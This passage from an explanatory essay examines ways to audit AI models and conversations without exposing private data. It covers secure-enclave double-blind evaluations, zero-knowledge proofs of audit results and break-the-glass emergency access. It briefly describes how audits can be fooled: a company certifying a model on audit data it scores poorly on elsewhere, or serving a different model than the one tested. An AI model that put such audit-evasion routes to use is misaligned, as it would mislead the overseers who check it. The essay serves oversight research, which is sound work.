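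The method also assumes that an authority can define the targets, that each person's status is fixed, and that an investigation will reveal it correctly. Infection with a virus fits these assumptions fairly well, but who counts as an "extremist" or an "abusive user" depends on who defines the term. *A First Step in Facilitating Searches for Bad Guys with Minimal Harm* (Lin, 2016) calls the two groups "good guys" and "bad guys", but the algorithm would work just as well for a government that defined journalists' sources as the targets. It also can't help with harms that nobody has defined.

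### Sending the question to the data

Outsiders can sometimes get an answer without seeing any records. In England, medical researchers do this through OpenSAFELY, a platform covering family doctors' records for more than 99% of the population. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *OpenSAFELY*. Researchers write their code outside the secure system and test it on made-up patients. The platform then runs the code on the real records, and the researchers see only the resulting tables and graphs. Someone checks these by hand before they leave the system, and a public website lists every query.

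*Eleven key measures for monitoring general practice clinical activity during COVID-19* studied 48 million adults this way. The study sent the same code to the systems of two companies that hold patients' records and combined the checked totals.

A public list of queries would be a useful addition to programmes such as Anthropic's 2026 research pilot, because anyone could then see what researchers had asked and whether they had tried many questions before reporting one.

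Health records are easier to study this way than conversations, though, because doctors record many diagnoses and treatments using standard codes. OpenSAFELY leaves out free text, but chatbot conversations are almost entirely free text, so the results also depend on how a model labels the conversations.

### Testing a model in a secure enclave

If auditors test an AI model by sending secret questions through the company's ordinary service, the company could see the questions and train its next model on them. To run the test themselves, the auditors would need a copy of the model, which the company doesn't want to hand over. A secure enclave, another name for the trusted execution environment Google uses with its Recorder app, lets the auditors keep their questions private and the company keep its model private.

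In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a test of one of Google's proprietary models in an enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the method:

1. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software running in the enclave.
2. Google and the evaluator each check that fingerprint against the software they agreed to.
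3. Google sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the results. It then shuts down.

The evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions, one set of which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. OpenMined, the non-profit that supplied the software to coordinate the test, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google saw neither the questions nor the answers, and that the evaluators never saw the model's weights.

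The enclave added less than 5% in computing overhead. Legal agreements and code review were a bigger burden. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The participants spent 28 minutes agreeing on and running a test with five rows of data. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that time.

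The price depends heavily on the hardware. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a small model in an enclave without a graphics processor, which cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments). Running it on the same kind of processor without the enclave cost $2.61, and running it on a graphics processor outside an enclave cost $0.12. A weakness of many audits is that the company may later serve a different model. With this design, a user can check cryptographically that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested.

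The Google test still required a lot of trust in Google. Evaluators couldn't inspect all of its code, and Google's own services helped verify the enclave. An enclave is meant to be secure unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude, but Google was both the cloud provider and the company being tested. AVERI, the research institute that ran one of the evaluations, knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. Trask and colleagues don't report the model's scores, so the pilot shows that such a test is possible but not how safe the model is.

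An enclave could also run an auditor's code on users' conversations. It would prove which program had run, but not that the company had supplied all the conversations.

### Proving a result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an auditor that a calculation produced a certain result without revealing the private numbers that went into it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to audit image classifiers and recommendation systems. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presented a version designed for language models.

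The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that binds it to one set of model weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses the test texts. The company runs the model on them, reports the score and supplies a proof that the committed weights produced that score.

The auditor has to choose the texts after the company has committed to the weights, because otherwise a valid proof can be badly misleading. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest company could get a model certified as over 99% accurate on an audit's data even though the model scored under 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

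Checking a proof takes less than half a second, but Liang and colleagues estimate that producing one takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, which is less than a page. Proving the results for 1,000 such texts one at a time would take about a day and a half on one graphics processor. The company would also need about half an hour to make the commitment, which it can reuse. These estimates add up separately measured parts of the calculation, using artificial inputs. The largest commercial models are also much bigger than the 13-billion-parameter model.

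*NanoZK* (2026), a system that proves a model's calculations layer by layer, takes minutes and explicitly excludes live conversation. Proofs are therefore practical for occasional audits but not for monitoring every reply.

The auditor doesn't have to trust a chip, as they would with an enclave, but must show the company the test texts, so the texts are no longer secret. Liang and colleagues also caution that a proof covers one stated property and is not a general guarantee of safety. Proof that a model refused 98% of an auditor's requests for forged letters wouldn't show that it would refuse Pell's request.

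### If the first stage sees nothing

The biggest weakness of staged access is that access stays narrow when the first test misses the harm. In the example with a million accounts, the screening test misses 10 of the 100 harmful accounts, so the history test never examines them. If the harm is of a new kind, the screening test may miss all 100.

Opening accounts at random wouldn't help much with a harm this rare. Staff would have to open about 30,000 accounts, nearly all of them innocent, to have a 95% chance of including even one of the 100 harmful ones.

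Warnings from outside are more useful. If a pharmacist reports a forged letter, staff have a reason to look for one particular conversation, even if the weekly total looked normal. They can find it only if someone kept it. Under zero data retention there may be no saved conversation, and under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards the customer holds the text.

### Emergencies and exceptions

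A two-day approval process is too slow if someone tells a chatbot that they plan to attack a school tonight. Hospitals handle similar emergencies with "break-the-glass" access, which *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026) describes. A doctor can override the normal limits to treat an unconscious patient but has to give a reason, and the software logs the access so that someone can review it afterwards. An AI company could adopt the same rule for threats to life. When the danger comes from an AI agent, the company can also pause the agent first, so that staff have time to follow the normal procedure.

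Emergency access can easily become routine. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital's patient record system and found that staff overrides were "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Nobody could realistically check for misuse, because the log was enormous and many of the stated reasons were uninformative or chosen from a preset list. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites Norwegian figures showing that staff had authorised their own access to about half of 100,000 patient records, and that about 45% of the system's users had done so.

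These findings don't show that the use of exceptions grew over time. Hospitals also differ from AI companies, since thousands of hospital staff may unexpectedly need a patient's record, whereas an AI company can restrict access to a small team. But that team will also be under pressure to act quickly, and calling a case urgent will be easier than waiting for a privacy officer.

A company can make this harder by requiring a written reason for each override, ending the access after a day and having someone outside the team review every case. It could also publish the number of overrides each year. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in the hospital's log suggested how to meet staff's needs without exceptions. For example, if an AI company's reviewers keep overriding the limits to check whether one account has written for several surgeries, the company should probably add each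 account's number of surgeries to the pseudonymised records.
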